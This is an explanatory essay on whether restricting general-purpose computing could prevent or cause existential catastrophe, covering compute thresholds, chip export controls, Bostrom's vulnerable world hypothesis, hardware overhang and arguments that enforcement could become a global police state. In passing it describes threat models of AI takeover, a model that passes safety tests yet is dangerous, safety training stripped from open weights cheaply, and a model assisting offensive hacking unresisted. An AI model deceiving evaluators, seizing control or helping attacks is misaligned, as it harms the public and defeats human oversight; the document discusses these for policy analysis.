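# Restricting general-purpose computing as a question of catastrophic risk

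## What a general-purpose computer is and what restricting one could mean

A general-purpose computer is a machine that can run any program, given enough memory and time. Laptops, phones and the servers in data centres are all general-purpose computers. Restricting general-purpose computing means using law, treaty or engineering to limit who may make, buy or operate these machines, or which programs their owners may run. Governments have done this on and off since the Cold War, mostly to keep fast computers away from military rivals. The newer proposals come largely from people worried about artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of computing power, and very few factories make the chips that supply it. Critics reply that a rule strict enough to work would restrict everybody's computer, and that the restrictions might remain after the danger had passed.

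Some people on each side of the debate over restricting general-purpose computers think the stakes include human extinction or a permanent loss of freedom. Whether a rule about chips could matter that much depends partly on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that a single machine can be programmed to do the work of any other computing machine.

### One machine for every program

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) proposes a precise definition of what a person can calculate by following rules. Its model is an imaginary machine with a finite number of internal states and a paper tape divided into squares. At each step, the machine reads the symbol on one square and finds the line for that symbol and its current state in a fixed table. The line specifies what the machine prints or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it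 enters next. The table completely defines the machine, and four lines are enough to define one that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever.

A table is a finite list, so it can be written as text. Turing spelled out each line in a seven-character alphabet and replaced the characters with digits, which turns the 0101 machine into a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. He then designed the universal machine, whose tape starts with the description of another machine. Further along the tape, it keeps a running record of the state and tape that the other machine would have. It compares the latest entry with the description until it finds the line that applies, writes the next entry, and repeats the cycle. With a different description on its tape, it does a different machine's work without being rebuilt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the construction depends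 on treating a program and the data it produces alike, as strings of letters to copy, compare and erase.

Turing's definition of computability assumes an endless tape and sets no limit on how long a calculation may take, but real computers have limited memory and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some functions that are computable in theory might need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

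The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* recounts that by the end of 1945, groups in Britain and the United States had set out to build an electronic universal machine. Five years later, Turing wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that "considerations of speed apart, it is unnecessary to design various new machines" for different computing jobs. One digital computer can do them all if it has enough storage and speed and is given a new program for each. The Manchester computer he used as an example could store about 165,000 binary digits. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory is the same kind of machine but holds roughly 800,000 times as much.

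An AI data centre is also a general-purpose computer. It contains tens of thousands of processors that are very good at doing many multiplications at once, wired together so that they can share one job. With enough storage attached, a phone could do the same calculations in the same order and reach the same result, but it would take far too long to be useful.

A general-purpose computer is hard to restrict because no single part of it does the dangerous thing, so engineers can't remove that part and leave the rest working. This difficulty is behind the writer Cory Doctorow's warning of a coming war on general-purpose computing. Screening programs is also difficult. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine described to it, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. By the same reasoning, no inspection program can determine, for every possible program, whether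 it will ever do a forbidden thing.

That proof covers every possible program running for unlimited time. It doesn't rule out a filter that recognises known programs, or one that is right most of the time. Nor does it rule out a device that stops any program after a fixed number of steps, which always works, whatever the program is for. Counting operations is much easier than judging a program's purpose, which is one reason proposals to restrict computing for AI so often set numerical limits.

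### How people count computing power

"Compute" is the usual word for computing power treated as a resource, like electricity or steel. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measure the size of a job and are easily confused with FLOP per second, which measure the speed of a machine.

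An AI chip is a processor built mainly for AI work in data centres. Analysts commonly compare the computing capacity of other chips with that of the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, and express the result in "H100-equivalents". AI chips are used for training and inference. Training makes a model by using examples to repeatedly adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model. A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a rule applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

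An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on the low-precision arithmetic that training uses. At 40% of that peak, a reasonable figure for a large training run, one H100 would need about 800 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10,000 of them would need 29 days. A laptop running continuously at 10¹² FLOP per second would need more than 300,000 years.

Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less computation than training it. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs two FLOP per parameter for each word fragment it produces, so a small model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion FLOP per fragment. The same laptop could do enough arithmetic for about 60 fragments a second, though in practice moving the parameters in and out of memory slows it down. A computer that can't feasibly train a large model can therefore still run a small one comfortably.

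### A ladder of restrictions

Restrictions on computing vary widely in how directly they affect personal computers. The table starts with the least direct. Its examples range in severity from a duty to report to an outright ban.

| What the rule limits | An example | Whom it touches directly |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Since 2019 the Dutch government has withheld the licence that the toolmaker ASML would need to ship its most advanced chip-printing machines to China | ASML and the few firms able to run a leading-edge factory |
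| Data centres | A US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, called for reports on clusters able to do 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about 100,000 H100s | Cloud companies and the largest AI developers |
| Sales of AI chips | In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for selling the most powerful AI chips to China | Chipmakers, resellers, and the firms and universities that want the chips |
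| Consumer graphics cards and PCs | US export rules of October 2023 caught the RTX 4090, an Nvidia card sold for playing games | Gamers, video editors, students, small laboratories |
| The software an owner may run | The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids, with exceptions, breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, even on one's own device | Anyone with a computer or a phone |

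The number of owners under the rule grows down the table, from a handful of companies to several billion people. Enforcement also changes. Inspectors can visit a large data centre, which draws as much power as a town and has an address, a grid connection and a corporate owner. Because they can't visit every home with a gaming PC, a rule at that level has to work through shops, manufacturers or something inside the machine.

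Restrictions aimed at AI chips or data centres could still affect ordinary users. The factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops, so a cap on factory output could raise the price of a phone. A restriction confined to data centres would spare household machines only while the activity of concern needs a data centre. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters (making it an "open-weight" model), anyone with enough memory can download and run it. To prevent that, a government would have to restrict graphics cards, software, or both. Rules that cover smaller clusters also come closer to household machines, and some draft treaties would start at a tiny fraction of the 100,000 chips in the American order.

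### Catastrophe, lock-in and trajectory

A rule can be unjust, expensive or popular without mattering to humanity's long-run future. Philosophers who study that future have terms for what would matter to it.

A global catastrophe does serious damage to human well-being across the world. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković write that an event that killed ten million people or cost ten trillion dollars would clearly qualify. The world can recover from such an event, but not from an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

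Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), divides existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is human extinction. In the second, permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defines as having roughly the greatest feasible productive power and control over nature. In the third, flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. In the fourth, subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity in a good state but later loses its prospects for good. The last three can all happen with many people alive. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of an AI that takes control of the world and keeps some humans alive, much as humans conserve giant pandas. Permanent stagnation is particularly relevant to computing because a worldwide ban on fast computers that nobody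 could ever lift could, at least in principle, cause it.

Lock-in is a state of the world whose main institutions or values can no longer be changed. Writers disagree about how long it must last. *Here Are The Pathways* uses the word for any feature of the world that stays stable for centuries or longer, while *Beyond Existential Risk* reserves it for arrangements that become effectively permanent. Most constitutions and empires in history would not meet the stricter definition. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), could make extreme kinds of lock-in technologically feasible for the first time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill gives a personal estimate that the variance in the value of the future will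 shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Lock-in isn't bad by definition, since a lasting institution might protect people or oppress them.

The idea of a trajectory change is broader. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) suggests imagining the world's future as a set of graphs showing wealth, technology, happiness and how well things are going overall over time. Some actions move the world along those curves faster, while trajectory changes alter the shape of the curves. Beckstead argues that Edison's light bulb is an example of faster movement, because somebody else would have invented one later. The US Constitution is a better candidate for a trajectory change, because a particular group of men wrote it, it could easily have come out differently, and it is now hard to alter.

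Beckstead counts preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. *Past and Future Trajectory Changes* leaves those cases out and sets three conditions for the rest: the effects must last extremely long, the change must not be one that would have happened a little later anyway, and it must be morally significant. This narrower sense is more useful for thinking about computing rules because it separates rules that affect whether humanity survives from rules that leave the survivors somewhat better or worse off. The second condition also excludes rules that only delay development. If every country capped AI training for ten years, then lifted the cap and resumed exactly where it had left off, the cap would have delayed development without changing its direction. If people had settled who controls the technology during those ten years, and the settlement lasted, the cap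 would have changed the direction of development as well as delaying it.

### Four possible answers

A restriction on computing could prevent a catastrophe only if the danger depends on large amounts of compute, or on freely available compute, and the restriction lasts long enough to make a difference.

Restricting general-purpose computing could also cause a catastrophe or entrench one. A rule might take away the tools people need to defend themselves, or concentrate computing in the hands of whoever grants the permits. A government that never intends to give up power might use the enforcement system to keep it.

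Restricting general-purpose computing could also slow or redirect long-run development without any catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions international agreements on compute caps as one way to alter the timing of AGI, to give humanity longer to deliberate before decisions become irreversible. A cap might also delay new medicines and gains in wealth, or change which countries' values have the most influence on those decisions.

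One rule can do several of these things at once, and *Beyond Existential Risk* supplies some bookkeeping for that. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with catastrophe itself counted as zero. Write b for carrying on as before and x for the action under consideration. The gain or loss from the action is then

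(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the action's "existential impact", which comes from changing the odds of catastrophe. The second is its "trajectory impact", which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. The paper gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also be permanently somewhat authoritarian, making the future 5% less valuable. With K_b set to 1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05, a net loss of 0.04 despite the lower risk of extinction. The figures are invented, but a worldwide limit on computing involves the same kind of trade-off. Leaving computing unrestricted involves the reverse, because it keeps the future freer but makes catastrophe more likely.

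A remaining possibility is that restrictions on computing do none of this. Smugglers, better algorithms or the next election might undo them within a few years. The dangers they target might be smaller than feared, or might need very little compute. In that case both terms of the sum are close to zero, leaving an ordinary political argument about privacy, property, trade and who may sell chips to whom.

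## The argument that freely available computing power could lead to catastrophe

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes the broadest argument for restricting a technology before it has hurt anyone. The argument applies to technology in general, not just computers. Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has pulled one out yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck. He sees no way to put a ball back, since people can't un-invent things.

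### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's version, anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could have begged other physicists to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have had to tell them why. Banning nuclear physics would have left many expelled physicists wondering what the secret was, and banning the ingredients would have meant confiscating everybody's glass and batteries, which some people would have hidden. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities anyway.

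The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States can't police people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
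2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Humanity might recover from that, so the threshold is lower than the one for existential catastrophe.

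Bostrom describes four ways a world can be vulnerable, and easily made weapons are only one of them. The table adds a possible computing version of each, which is not from Bostrom.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | A possible version in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes | A free AI model helps a small group make a pandemic virus |
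| Type-2a | Powerful actors gain strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Rival states rush to build AI they can't control, each afraid of coming second |
| Type-2b | A great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than the real thing | Companies each hand a few more decisions to AI, until people can't take them back |
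| Type-0 | A hidden danger fools even careful, cooperative users | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | A model passes every safety test and turns out to be dangerous |

Only the Type-1 case depends on ordinary people having the technology. The rivals in a Type-2a race would be governments or companies with huge data centres, so taking away gaming PCs would not affect them.

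### Four remedies and the freedom tag

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technological development, change people's motives, police them far more effectively, or govern the world far more effectively. He thinks the first two can do only a little. Stopping all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, which he calls permanent stagnation. It makes more sense to slow down particular dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development, but if attack stays permanently easier than defence, this only delays the danger. Changing motives is even less promising against easy nukes. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many it would take to cause a catastrophe.

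That leaves policing and global governance. To show what very effective policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound all day, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. If the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world GDP.

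Bostrom does not say whether this would be worth it, and he acknowledges that it could help a despotic government stay in power. A reader in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, an online discussion of the working paper, still thought he should reconsider the passage before publication.

The freedom tag would also make encryption pointless, because its cameras could see whatever the wearer typed and whatever was on the screen. A government with such a system would have little need to restrict which programs computers can run, because it could watch their owners instead. Restricting hardware is therefore an alternative to the tag, and its supporters can reasonably call it the milder one.

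Restricting general-purpose computing is one of the countermeasures that limit access to the materials and equipment a dangerous act requires. Bostrom thinks these work well against some threats and fail when the ingredients are already everywhere. Whether restricting computers would work therefore depends largely on whether they are hard to obtain, like plutonium, or widely available, like glass. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips is fairly like plutonium, while a gaming PC is much more like glass.

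### The argument applied to computers

Bostrom regards the truth of his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable, and he warns against relying too much on governance. But even if the urn does contain a black ball, that ball needn't be a computer program. An argument for restricting everyone's computers needs four further premises:

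1. Some program would devastate civilisation, or make it easy for its user to do so.
2. Hardware that ordinary people can get could run it.
3. Enough people would run it.
4. No defence short of restricting computers would be good enough.

All four premises have to be true. Someone who gives each one a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion only a 24% chance, though a 24% chance of devastation would still be terrible.

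### The dangerous program

The case that an uncontrolled AI would be catastrophic rests mostly on argument. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider what would happen if anyone soon built superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at everything strategically important. They think the default outcome is that people lose control and probably die out, because developers understand little about how their systems work and have no robust way to steer them. Barnett and Scher write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can test this forecast in advance.

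Some of the capabilities this argument depends on have been measured. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Newer models have gone well past that. This is evidence that AI can do more and more without supervision, but it is little help in judging whether such a system would turn on people.

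In biology, a program could contribute to catastrophe by helping someone make a deadly virus. AISI found that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, on writing laboratory protocols and on troubleshooting experiments. That matters because a biological weapon doesn't have to be easy to make to be a black ball. Bostrom imagines that a semi-skilled team of five could produce one bulky nuclear device in a year, and thinks civilisation might well cope. If the same team could produce a virus that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. But even a team that got perfect answers from a model would still need equipment, materials and practical skill.

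Cyberattack is the risk for which AI models' capability is best documented, though the case that it could cause a catastrophe is the weakest. In 2025 models began to complete tasks that AISI rates as expert level, which typically require ten years of experience. But the worst cyberattacks so far have fallen far below Bostrom's threshold. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, or roughly a ten-thousandth of a year's world GDP. To be catastrophic, an attack would have to disable something like electricity or food distribution in many countries for a long time.

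### The hardware it would need

If a dangerous program existed, it probably wouldn't stay in data centres for long. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

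The largest open-weight models are closer to the frontier, but they don't fit on a gaming card. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter, and a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. A small group could still rent a big enough server for tens of dollars an hour. "Ordinary hardware" therefore has to include rented hardware, though the cloud company can monitor its use.

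Estimates differ on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

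AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. British and American government testers later evaluated a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, together. According to The Decoder's news report *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did much worse than the leading American models at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. This is consistent with a short gap, because at the current rate of progress a model can be only a few months behind and still be far weaker.

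The second premise therefore looks mostly true of biology and cyberattack, after a delay of perhaps a year, unless every developer able to match the best models keeps its own private. It's less clearly true of uncontrolled AI, because a single copy on a gaming PC might be clever without being able to overpower anybody, and a million copies would need many data centres.

### Who would run it

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than about 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Most of them presumably lack the skill or patience for a complicated attack. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed. Advice from an AI is worrying mainly because it could supply the expertise such groups have lacked.

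Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this. Itay Knaan Harpaz (2026) reports in *We need a hardware moratorium now* that researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in under an hour for less than $2.50. He also argues that no safety work can survive the release of a model's weights. That's too sweeping, because a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and removing a model's refusals won't teach it that material. Still, refusals alone are weak protection. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped the government testers with offensive hacking without any resistance.

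The three dangers come from very different people. One group that wants to kill everybody is enough to cause a pandemic. Far more criminals attack computers, but most of them want money and depend on a working economy to get it. A company with good intentions could cause a disaster with uncontrolled AI because it believed its model was safe or feared that a rival would build it first.

If the danger comes from a few large firms, the public's computers are irrelevant to it, which is a serious problem for the argument about freely available computing. Barnett and Scher rate the risks in several possible futures, though the ratings are only their judgement. In a world with light regulation, they rate misuse and loss of control as high risks. If the US government took over frontier AI and raced ahead on its own, they rate misuse as a low risk, because few others would have the technology, but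 loss of control, war and harmful lock-in as high risks. On this view, taking powerful AI away from the public would solve the misuse problem but leave the others unsolved or make them worse.

### Whether defences could keep up

Bostrom writes that vulnerabilities can close as well as open. In his easy-nukes scenario, the vulnerable period would end if somebody found an affordable way to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* builds on this to object that the simple urn model treats each draw as independent, so no invention can make a later one safer, although real inventions often do. Bostrom partly concedes the point and suggests picturing some balls as tied together with elastic, so that pulling one out drags others along.

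Cyber defence fits the optimistic picture best. Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and can use the best private ones months before an equivalent is free to download. Once someone finds a flaw in a browser, its maker can send a fix to billions of machines. But the head start is shrinking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. A hospital or water company running twenty-year-old software may not be able to prepare within four months, or even within four years.

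Barnett and Scher discuss "defensive acceleration", or investing heavily in protective technology, but are pessimistic because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. The first covid vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was extraordinarily fast but still longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. However, an attacker would need more than a computer. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine, and requiring background checks for staff in some laboratories. These measures would limit access to the physical means of making a weapon without restricting computers.

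Nobody knows what an adequate defence against uncontrolled AI would be. If the AI were smarter than everyone trying to stop it, the only defence might be another AI that its makers could trust, which leads back to the original problem of whether anyone can build one.

The argument for restricting ordinary computers is therefore weaker than the argument for worrying about AI. The biological case is the strongest of the three, but even there, restricting computers would have to compete with controls on DNA. One reason not to wait for better evidence is Bostrom's point that a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, while a system for controlling it could take years to build. Barnett and Scher similarly want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt AI development, before deciding whether to use it.

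### Routes without AI

Open computing could in principle contribute to a catastrophe with no AI involved. Someone could write malware that spreads further and does more lasting harm than NotPetya did. Anyone can publish instantly and anonymously on the internet, so a recipe for a biological weapon could spread before a government knew it existed. Encryption could hide the people planning to use it. Bostrom also mentions that a clever combination of cryptography and financial incentives might let criminal organisations grow much larger. All of this takes very little computing power. An old laptop is enough to publish a document or send an encrypted message, so limits on fast chips wouldn't help with these dangers.

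Emulating a human brain in software would need an enormous amount of computing. Gwern's essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, written mostly around 2012, cites estimates from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ FLOP per second, depending on how much biological detail the emulation has to include. Roughly a thousand H100s could reach the low figure, but the high one is far beyond any existing computer. Some people regard emulated minds as an existential danger because they might be untrustworthy and could run very fast. The danger is speculative, but it led Gwern to ask whether a government could slow progress in computer hardware.

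### Why aim at the hardware

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gwern argues that governments could slow it because the most advanced chips come from very few factories. By one count from 2012, 20 manufacturers could make chips of an old generation, but only five could make the newest. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and by 2015 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was planning one for more than $26 billion. Small secret factories couldn't compete with factories that expensive. If regulation pushed production into smaller factories, chips would become more expensive and progress would slow, which is what the regulator would want.

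Interruptions to supply can also last longer than expected. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a region that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. For the storage company Backblaze, prices took two years to return to their earlier low, and then fell more slowly than they had before the floods. Gwern takes this as evidence that an industry doesn't simply catch up after a shock, although he notes that mergers among manufacturers probably contributed.

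He doesn't claim that anyone should slow Moore's law. More expensive chips would hurt poor countries in particular, and he writes that "any delay in economic growth also kills". He also thought China was very unlikely to join, because its government depends on economic growth and distrusts international agreements.

Software has no choke point comparable to those in chip production. As the campaign group PauseAI writes in *Implementing a Pause internationally*, software is just information and people can copy it easily. PauseAI estimates that training a model like GPT-4 takes 25,000 specialised chips at about $10,000 each. Google and AMD design competitors to Nvidia's chips, so PauseAI exaggerates when it writes that only Nvidia can make them. But all three companies rely on advanced factories, which in turn rely on ASML's machines.

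A government could instead ban large training runs without restricting the factories. The usual objection is hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up unused during a restriction and developers can use it at once when the restriction ends. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, illustrates the worry with a hypothetical worldwide five-year ban on AI progress, during which chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can suddenly train with much more compute than before, and AI could advance faster than people can adapt.

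The size of the leap depends on how fast chips improve. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagined a three-year pause in which Nvidia released three generations of graphics card. If each were four times as good as the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing after the pause. But Nvidia took more than two years to go from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, and at that pace, fourfold improvements would multiply computing per dollar by only about six in three years. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* also raises the question of whether developers would catch up to where they would have been without the pause or just resume at the old pace.

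Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. A reader on the AI Impacts blog replied that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper even during a pause. This possible difference is a good reason not to rely on the historical record here.

Some people have drawn the opposite conclusion, that AI should be built as fast as possible so that no spare hardware accumulates. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that racing also creates an overhang, because once a company has finished training a model, it can use the same chips to run large numbers of copies. The page adds that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the overhang argument in 2023 and then set about building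 far more computing hardware.

Knaan Harpaz proposes halting the production and sale of new AI chips for data centres that train AI. Governments would enforce this through export controls on ASML's machines and agreements with chip factories because, he argues, "it is easy to hide a datacenter, hard to hide a silicon fab". Existing data centres would keep running. He estimates the cost at trillions of dollars and accepts that existing chips might already be enough for a dangerous training run.

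A halt to chip production would stop hardware from accumulating, but researchers would go on finding better algorithms, and developers could apply them all at once when the halt ended. Knaan Harpaz answers that governments could lift the halt gradually. They could also lift a cap on training gradually, so this doesn't favour either policy. But a production halt would give more protection if the agreement collapsed, because a country would have to make new chips before it could use them, whereas under a training cap it would already have chips it could use the same day.

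The halt also leaves gaming cards on sale and does nothing about models that people have already downloaded. To keep dangerous models off computers with those cards, it would have to stop frontier development before anyone trained such a model, because open-weight developers would soon catch up once that development stopped. Even then, algorithmic progress would let smaller and smaller machines do the same work. PauseAI accepts that controls would have to tighten over the years and that governments should at some point stop hardware from becoming more capable. Before Gwern's essay, the researcher Anthony Berglas had proposed something similar, a law against making faster computers, and compared controlling chips to controlling plutonium. Gwern records that Berglas later stopped believing that restricting hardware could work.

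## The argument that restricting computers could itself be a lasting catastrophe

PauseAI expects controls on computing to tighten over the years, and critics worry that nobody can say where this would stop. Some mainly want people to keep control of their own computers. Others think that enforcing the controls could produce a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

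### Computers that overrule their owners

*The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011), a talk at a hackers' conference in Berlin, draws on the history of copy protection. Early software companies put deliberate defects on their floppy disks, or required a plug-in device, so that copied disks wouldn't work. This inconvenienced paying customers, and programmers soon removed the checks and shared the cracked copies.

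Publishers later tried encrypting files and supplying a program that would unlock them only under certain conditions. They then had to stop buyers from saving the unlocked file, finding the key hidden in the program, sharing what they had unlocked, and telling others how they had done it. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 led countries to outlaw much of this behavior, but copying kept getting easier.

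Doctorow thinks intelligent legislators keep passing such laws because a sensible rule of thumb misleads them. The rule is that a complicated product can lose a feature and still work, as a car does when legislators ban hands-free phones from it. People don't expect this of simple tools, so nobody would ask for a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. A computer looks like a complicated product, so people assume they can remove one program and leave the rest.

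Doctorow's central claim is that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except one. A company that sells an "appliance" that runs only approved programs is selling a full computer with extra software that monitors the owner and overrides the owner's choices. His example is Sony, which put hidden software on six million music CDs. The software shut down programs that tried to read the songs and made the operating system misreport which programs were running.

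This is a good argument about liberty, because enforcing a ban on a particular program requires giving somebody other than the owner the final say over the owner's machine, and they can then use that power for other purposes. Doctorow recounts that a school district near Philadelphia gave students laptops with hidden remote-access software and photographed the students thousands of times, including at home and asleep. The argument is weaker against limits on hardware, because an inspector can count the AI chips in a data centre without knowing which programs they run or controlling anybody's laptop.

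Doctorow also expects bans on programs to be "wholly ineffective", which is too strong. Apple has for years stopped iPhone owners from installing apps it hasn't approved, and few of them find a way round it. If he were right, there would be less reason to fear a tyranny based on locked computers, since people could unlock them. But the same software could fail as a safety measure and still work as a means of political control. To keep a dangerous model out of circulation, a lock has to defeat every skilled programmer, because one cracked copy is enough, whereas a lock used to watch a population only has to work on most people.

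Doctorow accepts that some future programs will frighten even him, and he makes no claim about extinction or permanent tyranny. The loss of control he describes would become an existential catastrophe only if it extended across the world, took away far more than people's choice of software, and could not be reversed.

### From a pause to a police state

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) described how a restriction might come to have all of those features. He was writing about an indefinite pause on advanced AI, meaning legal limits that have no fixed end date and delay the technology's spread by more than ten years. He was undecided about short pauses.

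Barnett first observes that governments often extend temporary bans. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Other moratoriums have ended quickly, such as the one biologists adopted in 1974 on recombinant DNA research. Barnett expects a pause on AI to be more like the German case, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. If the worry is that an AI might hide its intentions even from careful inspectors, it might take developers decades to meet a demand for proof.

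Meanwhile, the banned activity would get cheaper. Barnett thinks it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, based on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. In 2023 that much computing cost around $1 million. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, further progress could cancel the increase within a decade. Algorithms have improved even faster. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given result in computer vision halved every nine months, though with wide uncertainty.

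If both trends continued for ten years, the same result would cost less than 1/100,000 as much. A ban would probably slow both trends, since researchers would have fewer large experiments to learn from and manufacturers might have less reason to improve their chips. But even much slower progress would eventually let small companies, and later individuals, afford the banned training run.

The reward for breaking the ban would also be very large. Governments have repeatedly tried and failed to get rid of tax havens, because a country can attract foreign money by offering low taxes. Barnett thinks a country that developed advanced AI while others abstained could gain much more than any tax haven, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

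Barnett concludes that a long pause would need strong worldwide enforcement, probably by a world government, and that creating one might mean going to war with countries that refused to join. Enforcers would have to watch more than data centres, because researchers can improve algorithms with small experiments and publish the results online. Stopping them would require policing what people normally regard as free speech. Barnett uses Bostrom's freedom tag to illustrate how far enforcement might go. He thinks a global police state is plausibly the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades, though he says he is uncertain.

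Finally, Barnett argues that the damage could outlast the pause. East and West Germany had similar political cultures before the country's division, but decades of communist rule left East Germans more likely to vote for socialist politicians long after reunification. People who had lived under a pause for centuries might also come to see technological stagnation as natural and never lift the pause, although he doesn't find this particularly plausible.

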